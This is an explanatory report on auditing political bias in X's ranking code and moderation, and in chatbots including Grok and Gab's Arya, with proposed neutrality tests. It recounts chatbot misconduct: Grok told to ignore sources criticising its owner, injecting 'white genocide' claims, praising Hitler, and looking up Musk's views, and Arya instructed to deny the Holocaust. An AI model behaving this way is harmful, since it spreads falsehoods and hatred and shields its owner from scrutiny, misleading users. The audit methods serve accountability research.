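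Like the systems in the previous section, Grox works from policy prompts, which X has not published. According to a code comment quoted in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, by Clayton Bax, X excluded the prompts "to reduce gameability of the system". That is a fair reason to withhold a spam prompt, since spammers would test their posts against it, but a weaker one for withholding a prompt about hate or violence, because people have to know a rule to follow it. Without the prompts, outsiders can't run the two-way swap test on Grox.

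They also may not know which model to test. Bax found that one reply-scoring check refers to Grok models, while the check for coordinated spam refers to Gemma, Google's family of open models. He could not tell from the code which version of Gemma it was.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found a more sensitive label in X's 2025 code, which the company has since rewritten. When switched on, the code's Grok component labelled each post with a political inclination, such as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for metrics and doesn't affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, score adjustment or model input in the release that used the label, which is consistent with the comment. But the software could log how many left-wing and right-wing posts each user saw. That setting was off by default, and the release doesn't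 show whether X turned it on or what it did with the counts. The release also doesn't define "left", "right", "spam" or "low quality".

### What X released in 2026

X first published ranking code in March 2023. Bekavac and Mayer found two substantial updates to it, in July 2023 and September 2025, although Social Media Today writes that the company never updated it. *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026) reports that on January 10, 2026, Musk promised a new release within a week and another every four weeks. The January release came three days late, and the next major one took almost four months.

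| Release | What X disclosed | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | The structure of the new feed and its scoring formula | The values of the weights; the trained ranking model |
| May 15 | A version that outsiders can run, with a small demonstration model; Grox; the placing of advertisements | The values of the weights; the full-size ranking model |
| August 13 | The values of the weights; the visibility rules; 10 to 15 times as much code as before | The full-size ranking model; Grox's prompts; some cut-offs and rule files; the advertising auction |

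"Weights" can mean two things, which has confused some of the coverage. The weights in the scoring formula are a few dozen numbers that people choose, and X published them in August. Engineers also use the word for the much larger set of numbers that a model learns in training. X has not published those for the version of Phoenix that runs the site. The demonstration model has only two layers, and Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* notes that X's documentation describes the real one as larger without giving its size. An outsider can therefore reproduce the final weighted sum but not the predictions that go into it.

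The missing cut-offs matter because, like a classifier's threshold, they determine how X weighs missed violations against wrongful penalties. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, found that X had replaced several of them with the figure 9.99. Readers can see that a post over a certain severity gets a penalty, but not what that severity is, so they can't tell how X weighs the two errors.

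Researchers were unimpressed by the January release, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer counted 13 places where working parts depended on something X hadn't released. One of the gaps was the real values of 30 scoring weights, which were all set to zero in the public version. The August release answered part of the criticism by supplying working values. But no release can let people outside X confirm that the public code is the code that runs the site.

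Few people will read the code themselves. X's head of product, Keith Coleman, suggests users give it to a language model along with their account data. Bax says the most widely shared summary of the August release came from X's own Grok. Users who want an independent answer would need at least to ask another company's model and check the lines of code it cites.

### The exemptions in the reply-spam code

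Bax's most interesting finding concerns replies. He read the code that looks for coordinated spam in a thread and found that it skips several kinds of reply:

- replies in threads started by an account with fewer than 1,000 followers;
- replies that are only one level deep;
- replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score, or with the grey badge that X gives to governments, officials and multilateral organisations;
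- replies from Grok itself.

There are practical reasons for the follower limit, since running a language model costs money and spam does more damage where more people will see it. Yet X's announcement mentioned neither the limit nor the exemption for governments, although both decide who gets protection and who escapes scrutiny. They favour large and official accounts, but don't obviously favour the left or the right.

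Under this code, an account could also lose its reach in a thread without receiving a label. When the system detects a spam reply, it sets the reply's ranking score to zero and attaches a safety label. For reputable and grey-badge accounts, it skips the label but can still set the score to zero.

Bax notes that in the coordinated-spam check, an exempt account's own reply would seldom reach that stage, though the system can still flag an exempt author further up the thread. A different check, for threads that involve an account with over 15,000 followers, has no such exemption at the start, so the mismatch can arise there directly, though only X knows how often it does. This is one person's reading, but he names the files and the exact version, so another programmer can check it.

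### What Under the Hood can show

"Under the Hood" is a page in X's settings where users can download a data file listing the labels X applied to their posts and account in the past month. X released it alongside the August code, at first to a random selection of accounts at least a year old. Users must also have posted at least ten times in that month, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report.

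In September, X extended the tool to show when it has limited a post or account to comply with local law, as Washenko reported in *X Now Tells Users When Local Laws Have Reduced Their Posts' Visibility* (2026). The tool also names the country that asked, according to Begeek's *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (2026). This helps sort rules by origin, since users can tell a government's demand from a decision by X. Begeek also complains that the file is hard to read and that only some accounts can get it.

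A label in the file is good evidence that X limited something, but an empty file is much weaker evidence that it didn't. As far as Bax could tell from the code, the tool covers labels but not ranking scores, so it would probably miss zero scores that have no label. It also can't show that a post did badly because X had changed the weight on replies.

### Experiments and audits of the feed

Outside researchers can learn more by comparing what the ranking software shows people with what they would see in a chronological feed. Twitter made this comparison itself before Musk bought the company. Its study, which Bekavac and Mayer cite, found that the algorithm boosted the mainstream right more than the left in six of the seven countries covered. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit during the 2022 American midterm elections, found that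 the algorithm affected the partisan balance of feeds, but much less than users' choice of whom to follow.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examined real users' feeds from after Musk bought Twitter but before it was renamed X. The algorithm gave right-leaning accounts extra exposure. These accounts may have posted more agitating material or received more attention from Musk, both of which were associated with higher exposure. Those explanations fitted the pattern better than a preference for the accounts' politics.

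The strongest evidence about effects on users is a field experiment published in *Nature* in February 2026 and summarised in Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions to the right. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party allegiance didn't change significantly.

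Turning the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. The researchers think the algorithm had led these people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was turned off. Because participants were assigned to feeds at random, differences between the people who choose each feed are unlikely to explain the shift. But the experiment tested the 2023 algorithm, not the Grok-based ranking that X published in 2026.

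In a 2024 study, Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic compared the reach of Musk's account with that of other prominent users and found a sudden change around July 13, 2024, the day he endorsed Donald Trump. Afterwards, views of his posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238%, larger increases than the other accounts had. But a gunman also shot at Trump that day, and an endorsement from the platform's owner was big news, so interest in Musk's posts would have grown even if X had not boosted them.

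A simple boost seems unlikely to explain the figures on its own. Reposts per view rose by about 42% (3.38 ÷ 2.38), whereas showing his posts to more people would probably have left that rate flat or lowered it. Graham and Andrejevic's comparison of the parties gives more reason to suspect a boost. Republican-leaning accounts gained views relative to Democratic-leaning ones but didn't gain likes or reposts in the same way, as one might expect if the software had shown their posts to people who hadn't asked for them. But this is a before-and-after comparison in an extraordinary week, and it can't identify what changed in the code.

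Newer research supports the engagement explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which found that X prioritized engagement and showed Democrats more posts designed to provoke anger than it showed Republicans. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says the problem is that the software wrongly counts outrage as interest. Democrats may get more of these posts because they argue with them, but the cause is still unclear.

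### Telling intention from the pursuit of engagement

A feed may lean right because its owner wants it to, or because its software promotes whatever provokes people. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that the bias now sits in the trained model, which has learned to show posts that get many reactions, and that populist and right-wing accounts are good at getting them. This is plausible because Twitter found a rightward tilt under its previous management, which had no evident wish to help the right.

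Special treatment of a named person or group is the clearest sign of intention. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that engineers had multiplied the scores of Musk's posts by 1,000, after one of his posts about the Super Bowl got fewer views than President Biden's. If the report is right, the multiplier is enough to explain his reach that week. The code that X published the next month also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* cautions that doubling a score doesn't double a post's readers, but X clearly meant to favour its customers.

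The 2023 code also had categories for posts by Musk, Democrats and Republicans. These sorted posts for statistics, and nobody showed that they raised a post's score. Leibniz-HBI therefore reads too much into the code when it says that earlier versions revealed a preference for Musk's posts and measurements favouring Republicans. The categories do suggest that somebody at the company wanted to know how these posts were doing.

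If an auditor finds no special treatment, the next step is to compare posts with the same predicted likes, replies and reports. Suppose X took 1,000 such posts from each side. If the right-wing posts still reached more people, the weights and predictions couldn't explain the gap, and the auditor should look for a hidden label or adjustment. If the gap disappeared, the cause would be the predictions or how the weights reward them. The auditor should then check the predictions against what users did, in case the model overestimates one side's appeal. X could run this comparison on its own records, but outsiders can't without the full-size model.

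Even if engagement explained the whole tilt, the owner would still bear some responsibility. Somebody decided that a reply is worth ten likes, and X revised its penalties several times in the autumn of 2026. When the January code came out, Musk wrote that "the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements". If a company knows that its formula favours one side and could quickly change it but doesn't, it is responsible for keeping the tilt. That is a less serious charge than having designed the tilt, and it needs different evidence: a current measurement of the tilt, and proof that the people who set the weights had seen it.

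## Checking the instructions given to a platform's chatbot

A user of X who doubts a post can reply "@grok is this true?" and usually gets a public answer within seconds. Grok is made by xAI, Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Its answers guide readers on whether to believe a post, much as a fact-checker's label would, though it doesn't remove posts. Its owner can change Grok's instructions without changing the platform's published rules.

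According to Indicator's *Grok is this true?*, the question in its title was the most common message to Grok in the bot's first six months on X, from March 2025. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks to Grok and a bot from Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all messages to the two bots. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sorted messages to Grok in all languages and put the share of fact-check requests at 17.8%. They also found that a typical answer reaches only a small audience.

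X's official system for corrections is Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes and X displays those that other volunteers rate as helpful. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined 29,294 posts from January and February 2026 that people had asked Grok about, and found a displayed note on only 968, or 3.3%. Readers often have little information about why Grok reached a verdict, since only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches.

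### System prompts and training

A chatbot gets most of its knowledge and behavior from training, which is slow and expensive, and nobody can read the result like a document. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that the software places before every user's message. Users normally don't see it. It works like the policy prompts that moderation models use, but it governs what the chatbot writes instead of which posts stay up.

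An employee can edit a system prompt in minutes and restore the old version just as quickly, without changing the model. Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, and the pages they find influence the reply. A slanted answer can therefore come from the prompt, the training or the search results, and an auditor has to work out which.

### Gab's default character

Gab launched a chatbot service, Gab AI, in January 2024. It soon offered 91 characters, including versions of Adolf Hitler, Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Mother Teresa. The default was called Arya. Gilbert reported in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that Arya's instructions told it to believe that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated", that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 election was rigged. They also told it to oppose vaccines and to write "illegal aliens" instead of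 "undocumented immigrants". Arya's answers were consistent with these instructions. For example, it falsely claimed that Trump had won in 2020.

Andrew Torba, Gab's owner, didn't deny the report. He told WIRED that the service was "unbiased and uncensored in that it allows various views to be presented". That is partly true of the whole collection, since users could build characters with any outlook, and a character called Far-Left Helen described Torba as a far-right extremist. It isn't true of Arya, because Gab had told it which conclusions to reach, whereas an uncensored model would be free to reach conclusions that other companies block. Arya fits what Torba had written a month earlier, that every chatbot "carries the bias of its creators".

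Since July 2025, X users have also been able to tag Gab's bot under posts, as they do with Grok. Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, says in *Gab AI* that the bot has written tens of thousands of replies there. The published instructions date from early 2024, and Gab may have changed them since.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok had instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI and "thought it would help". He said Musk wasn't involved and the company had reversed the change. Outsiders can't confirm who ordered it, but the first question for written rules was whether a rule protects the owner personally,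 and this one plainly did. If an employee did act alone, they apparently believed shielding Musk was part of the job.

The next change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary, a streaming service's new name or cuts to Medicaid. There is no evidence of such a genocide, but Musk, who grew up there, often posts about violence against white South Africans. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" instructing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the company didn't name the person responsible. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

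The replies were less one-sided than the headlines suggested. Grok's answer about the baseball player called the genocide claim "highly debated" and mentioned that South African courts had described it as imagined. If the instruction was meant to make Grok endorse the claim, it only partly succeeded.

Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and on July 4 he announced an improved version. That weekend, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. xAI temporarily took it offline.

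Many observers blamed the new lines, but xAI blamed an outdated set of instructions that it said Grok had received. According to its statement, quoted in Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), these told Grok to be "maximally based", slang for defying "woke" opinion, to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to mimic the tone of users' posts, which led it to mirror extremist users. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows such prompts closely, points out that the line about offending people never appeared in the prompts xAI had published. So either xAI had left out instructions that were in use, two months after promising to publish them, or its explanation was wrong.

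Willison also quotes another programmer, Ian Bicking, who doubted that the prompt could be the full explanation because a similar edit wouldn't turn other companies' models into Nazis. On that view, xAI's training had left Grok unusually easy to influence in this way, whichever lines of the prompt were responsible.

Grok 4, which came out the day after the Hitler posts, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before giving its opinion on a controversial subject. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt by asking whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), the official prompt didn't instruct the model to look up Musk's views, and it didn't do so when asked about the best type of mango. Changing "who do you support" to "who should one support" produced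 a longer answer with a range of sources.

xAI's explanation was that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, knew that xAI had made it, and looked for the views of the company or its owner. Techdirt called the searches deliberate deception. The effect of the wording fits xAI's account better, since a secret rule to follow Musk would presumably have applied to both versions of the question. xAI said it was working on a fix to the model itself. Meanwhile it added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis", free of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

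This episode is the hardest for an auditor to catch, because someone who read the prompt would have found nothing wrong. Musk's opinions could influence Grok's answers even though, by xAI's account, nobody had told the model to use them.

### When the bot contradicts its owner

Grok's answers often contradict Musk and his political allies. Platformer noted in May 2025 that they had contradicted him many times, including on immigration and transgender issues. Raw Story's *MAGA pundit implodes debating Grok about Trump* (2026) describes a conservative commentator who demanded, without success, that Grok agree the 2020 election was stolen.

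Renault and colleagues found more broadly that both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if its author leaned Republican. This doesn't show how often each party's supporters post falsehoods, because users chose which posts to ask about, and users from both parties asked more often about Republicans' posts. But earlier research found the same pattern in ratings by professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary people. An owner who simply wanted Grok to help his own side is unlikely to have chosen this result.

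Grok's rate of agreement with human fact-checkers understates its accuracy. On a sample of 100 posts, its public bot agreed with them 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, but the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. In newer figures from the same research, which Wack and Warren cite, Grok-3 agreed with a professional 57.9% of the time on 188 posts, nearly as often as the professionals agreed with each other (59.3%). Because professionals disagree this often, a single fact-checker is a poor standard for judging a bot.

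Musk's reputation may matter even when Grok is right. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity affected the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, which didn't happen with Perplexity.

An owner can influence a chatbot through its sources, as Truth Social shows. Its owner, Trump Media, launched Truth Search AI in August 2025, using Perplexity's technology. Axios asked the tool several political questions and found that it relied heavily on conservative outlets, especially Fox News, while Perplexity's public version used a wider range. Perplexity said Truth Social chose the sources. Yet when *The Washington Post* tried the tool that month, the tool answered that the 2020 election was not stolen and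 that tariffs are a tax on Americans, contradicting Trump on both.

These were small tests from the tool's first weeks, and Truth Social may have changed its settings since, but they suggest that a narrow choice of sources doesn't guarantee the answers an owner wants. Conservative outlets also reported who won in 2020, and the model's training data also covered the election. Other leading models give similar answers. International Finance describes tests in which journalists put Trump's most repeated claims to several chatbots, including Grok and Perplexity, which refuted them.

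Sources probably matter more when a question has no factual answer. In October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races. It asked each question three times, let the models search the web and told them not to hedge. The counts below come from a Taiwanese news report, *AI也有政黨傾向？* (Lin, 2026).

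| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| A Republican | 952 | 29 |
| A Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Another answer | 24 | 13 |
| Refusal | 375 | 313 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

When naming a candidate from one of the two main parties, Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time, while OpenAI's model chose the Democrat 97% of the time. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of Grok's answers, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared for 23%. Grok also used nonpartisan sites.

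When the researchers turned off search and supplied the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. This suggests it relied on search results to choose, though the researchers had changed two things at once. OpenAI objected that the test used an interface for developers and didn't represent ChatGPT. The objection is fair, because both companies' ordinary chat apps refused to answer the same question. But other businesses build products on the developer versions.

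One version of Grok can thus reject Trump's claims about the 2020 election while another recommends his party's candidates. An auditor might conclude that Musk had little influence on the bot after asking only about facts, or that it was a Republican campaign tool after asking only for voting advice.

### Why short instructions misfire

An edit to the system prompt can take effect from the next reply, because the software sends the prompt with every message. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how these systems respond.

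For the same reason, an instruction can affect unrelated answers. The model receives it before questions about baseball as well as questions about South Africa, and has to determine whether it applies. A condition such as "only if the user asks about South Africa" would help, but the model could still apply the instruction wrongly. The writer of an instruction may also fail to foresee its effects. The July 2025 instruction to mimic users' tone had no political content, but some of those users were antisemites.

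A model's training also limits what a prompt can change. Telling Grok that the media are biased doesn't erase what it learned from news reports and reference works. Prompts also had only a partial effect in the persona experiments described earlier, where models followed one half of a political instruction but not the other.

After a user complained that Grok accepted human-caused climate change, Musk wrote that his attempts to make it less left-wing too easily turned it into "mechahitler". Techdirt reads this as an admission that he wants Grok to reject facts. That may be right about his aims, but the remark also shows that his means of controlling Grok were crude.

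Companies can also change the model itself rather than its instructions. In 2024 Anthropic strengthened the pattern inside its Claude model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. The altered version brought up the bridge constantly, even when users asked how to spend ten dollars. An owner can also retrain a model on selected examples, which leaves no written instruction for outsiders to check. In June 2025, Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train Grok. The replies included false claims that secondhand smoke is harmless and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of deaths. Whether such claims would have reached the model depends on how xAI filtered the replies.

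### Checking published prompts

The first check is to read the chatbot's prompt, but few companies publish it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI and Anthropic published theirs, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab still publishing the prompts for its chat products.

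xAI's prompts are still online but look out of date. In September 2026, the code-sharing page of SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, showed that the prompts for Grok's chat assistant and its bot on X had last changed on November 18, 2025. By October the company was offering Grok 4.7. It is unlikely, though possible, that the prompts had stayed the same for almost a year. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) adds that Convovo noticed extra, invisible instructions in some Grok requests. They may be harmless, but an auditor shouldn't assume that the published files show what Grok is following now.

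A useful disclosure would give the full prompt for each product, with the date of every change and the name of whoever approved it. Anthropic's disclosure comes closest, but it doesn't cover the developer version of Claude and leaves out the descriptions of the tools the model can use. Willison turned Anthropic's page into dated files, which makes it easy to see what changed between versions.

Auditors should also save their own copies, because a company can alter its records. Grokipedia, the Grok-written encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, used to show readers which suggested edits it had accepted. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that many edits once listed as accepted later appeared as rejected, even where the article seemed to include them. A rewrite of the site in March had apparently broken the log.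 DiResta and Robertson could establish this only because other researchers had saved the earlier records.

If the developer version is available, an auditor can give it the published prompt and compare its answers with the public bot's. A large difference would suggest that the public bot has other instructions, uses another version of the model or finds different sources. For example, Renault and colleagues found that developer versions of Grok agreed with human fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did.

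### Repeating questions before and after a change

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one striking answer proves little. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) documented conflicting answers from Grok about the same events. An auditor therefore needs to ask each question many times before and after a change.

The questions should cover the subject of the new instruction, related subjects and things that have nothing to do with it. Suppose a platform adds an instruction to ignore criticism of its owner, and an auditor asks three questions 50 times each on the day before and the day after. These results are invented:

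| Question | Answers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who spreads the most misinformation here? | Those naming the owner | 31 | 4 |
| Is the owner's post about vaccines true? | Those saying no | 40 | 33 |
| How much does this baseball player earn? | Those mentioning politics | 0 | 6 |

The first result is far too large to be chance. The second, a fall from 80% to 66%, could easily be chance with only 50 answers a day, so the auditor should ask again before drawing a conclusion. The third is small but worth investigating, because there is no reason for an answer about a player's salary to mention politics.

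The auditor should ask another company's bot the same questions on both days. If that bot's answers also change, the cause may be news that both bots found when they searched. Using several accounts would also help. Willison's weblog cites a 2024 finding that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, so two people could ask the same question and be treated differently.

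An auditor who regularly repeats the same questions can also detect changes that a company doesn't announce. The auditor should ask for both the bot's opinions and facts, and save each answer with its list of sources. A test with only factual questions could have missed Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts.

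## Testing a moderation system for political neutrality

An auditor may trace a removal to a rule, a classifier, a prompt or a weight and still not know whether to call it politically biased. That depends on what "neutral" means, and people use the word in at least five senses.

| Meaning of neutrality | Test | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The rule names no viewpoint | Swap the political terms in the rule and see whether it still protects both sides | The full rule, with its examples and word lists |
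| Mirrored posts get equal treatment | Submit pairs of posts that differ only in their political side, and count the split verdicts | Access to the system, or to its model and prompt |
| Error rates are equal across groups | Compare recall, and the share of permitted posts wrongly flagged, for each group | A labelled sample that includes posts left up, with the authors' politics |
| Sanction rates are equal across groups | Compare the share of each group's posts or accounts that the platform sanctions | Records of sanctions, with the authors' politics |
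| All sides could accept the rule's justification | Ask people on each side whether they accept the reason given | The stated reason, and a survey of each side |

Procedural neutrality means applying a rule the same way whatever the speaker's politics. Researchers can test for it with either mirrored posts or error rates. Outcome neutrality means sanctioning political groups at equal rates. In many public arguments about bias, one side demands procedural neutrality and the other replies with figures about outcomes.

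### What the tests can catch

A rule's wording is the easiest thing to check, and most rules are worded neutrally. X's treatment of "cis" as a slur is not neutral unless X also warns people who type the equivalent words for transgender people. But a neutrally worded rule can still suit one side. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* reports a survey of 3,057 Americans in which Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say they would mute, block or unfollow people for false, mean or hateful content, while Republicans were more likely to say so about "woke" content. A ban on hateful posts mentions neither party, but it is closer to what the Democrats wanted. An owner can therefore favour a side by choosing which neutrally worded rules to write.

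For the mirrored test, an auditor writes pairs such as "Republicans are vermin" and "Democrats are vermin" and gives both to the system. Suppose the system removes only one statement in 40 of 500 pairs, and in 30 of those 40 it removes the attack on Democrats. A system with no political leaning would produce a split at least that lopsided in only about two of every thousand tests. The auditor should also try the same text with different author biographies. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of consistency "uniform neutrality". One of its examples is a chatbot that expresses a similar sentiment about Trump and Obama.

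That example shows a weakness of the test, because two presidents may deserve different assessments. Factual claims can differ too. Of "Biden won the 2020 election" and "Trump won the 2020 election", only the first is true, so a rule against election falsehoods should treat them differently. The test works better for insults, though a word may have a nastier history when used against one side. It helps to have people from both parties first rate the severity of the statements in each pair, and to drop pairs whose ratings don't match.

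Measuring error rates requires real posts labeled by people, since vendors' tools disagree too much for one to serve as the standard for another. Overall accuracy can hide a difference in recall. In the persona experiments by Civelli and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B was about equally accurate as a right-wing authoritarian and as a left-wing libertarian, but its recall was 73.8% in the first role and 83.5% in the second. Small samples can also mislead. With 100 rule-breaking posts from one group and 200 from the other, recalls of 80% for the first and 72% for the second could easily differ by chance.

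### Why an even-handed system removes unequal numbers

In a hypothetical example, two political groups publish 1,000 posts each. In Group A, 100 posts break the rule, and in Group B, 200 do. The system catches 80% of each group's violations and wrongly flags 5% of each group's permitted posts.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 100 | 200 |
| Removed correctly | 80 | 160 |
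| Removed wrongly | 45 | 40 |
| Total removed | 125 | 200 |
| Precision | 64% | 80% |

Group B loses 60% more posts than Group A, although the system makes errors at the same rates for both. A group's removal rate is b × r + (1 − b) × f, where b is the share of its posts that break the rule, r is the recall and f is the share of permitted posts that the system wrongly flags. Since r and f are the same for both groups, the gap between their removal rates is the difference in b multiplied by (r − f). Here that is 0.1 × 0.75, or 75 posts in a thousand. The gap disappears only if both groups break the rule equally often, or if r equals f, in which case the system flags permitted posts as readily as forbidden ones and is useless. Greater accuracy would not close the gap, since a perfect system would still remove 100 of every thousand posts from Group A and 200 of every thousand from Group B.

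An owner who insisted on equal removals could cut Group B's total to 125. If the system still wrongly removed 40 of B's permitted posts, it could catch only 85 of B's 200 violations, a recall of 42.5%. The owner could instead raise Group A's total to 200. With recall still at 80%, the system would have to remove 120 of A's permitted posts instead of 45. Either way, the system could treat identical posts differently because of their authors' politics.

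Group A could also object, because 36% of its 125 removals were mistakes, compared with 20% of Group B's. To give both groups a precision of 80% at the same recall, the system could wrongly remove only 20 of A's permitted posts, or 2.2%, which is less than half the rate for B. So even "equal error rates" is ambiguous, and auditors have to say in advance which error rate they will compare.

Removal totals alone can't show whether a system is fair. Suppose each group had broken the rule 100 times, and the system treated Group A as before but was harsher on Group B, catching 95 violations and wrongly removing 105 permitted posts. The totals would again be 125 and 200. Somebody has to read the posts to tell this biased system from the even-handed one.

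The American political philosopher John Rawls described a similar conflict. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he argued that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect could not all hold at once, and he thought neutrality of effect impossible. He was writing about how institutions such as schools influence the ways of life people adopt, an influence no government can make equal. A platform can equalise removal counts, however, but if the groups behave differently, it has to treat people unequally to do so.

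### Suspensions after the 2020 election

Mohsen Mosleh, Qi Yang and colleagues published the best-known study of this problem in *Nature* in October 2024. MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) describes the design. In October 2020 the researchers identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags and randomly sampled 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. They measured how often each person had linked to low-quality news sites in the month before the election, and nine months later checked which accounts Twitter had suspended.

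Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to 1. But the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Even a politically neutral policy against misinformation would therefore have led to more suspensions in the Trump group. The researchers found similar associations between conservatism and low-quality news in seven other datasets covering 16 countries from 2016 to 2023.

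The two ratios nearly match, which suggests that the links led to the suspensions but doesn't prove it. The nine months included the attack on the Capitol, and Twitter also suspended accounts for incitement, spam and much else. David Rand, one of the researchers, said that the sample didn't represent conservatives or liberals in general, and that the argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts. The study undermines one popular argument that Twitter was biased, but MIT Sloan acknowledges that the analyses don't rule out bias by the platforms.

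### Whether the judges of quality were biased

To identify low-quality news sites, the researchers had eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the trustworthiness of 60 sites, 20 each from the mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake-news categories. Both sets of ratings gave the fourfold difference. The ordinary people's ratings matter because a conservative could reasonably suspect that fact-checkers had marked down conservative sites.

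In *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, an earlier study, researchers built such a rating by surveying 970 Americans. They averaged the scores separately for those who preferred the Democrats and those who preferred the Republicans, then averaged the two results, so each party counts for half however many of its supporters answer. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* reports an extremely high correlation between ratings from balanced groups and those from fact-checkers.

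Averaging ratings from a politically balanced panel can hide disagreement between the parties. If Democrats give a site 1 out of 5 and Republicans give it 3, the average is 2, so the site looks poor even though Republicans find it middling. Panels made up only of Republicans would better address this problem. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* (2024), a secondhand summary, reports that Trump supporters also shared more links to sites that such panels found untrustworthy.

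The balanced ratings are a good answer to the charge that liberal experts created the difference, but other objections remain. Researchers chose the 60 sites, and a different list might have produced a different ratio. A site's rating is also a crude guide to a post, since an untrustworthy site can publish a true story and a post can link to a false story to rebut it. And the ratings can't show that a platform should punish misinformation at all.

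### Which party's posts get Community Notes

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) avoided the first two problems by using Community Notes, which are corrections that X's users write about individual posts. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. The researchers used 218,382 English notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, and inferred each poster's party from the accounts the person followed. When two methods of doing this disagreed or one gave no result, they used a language model to infer the party from the person's recent posts.

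| | Posts by Republicans | Posts by Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all proposed notes | 60% | 40% |
| Proposed notes that users rated helpful | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Number of helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 |

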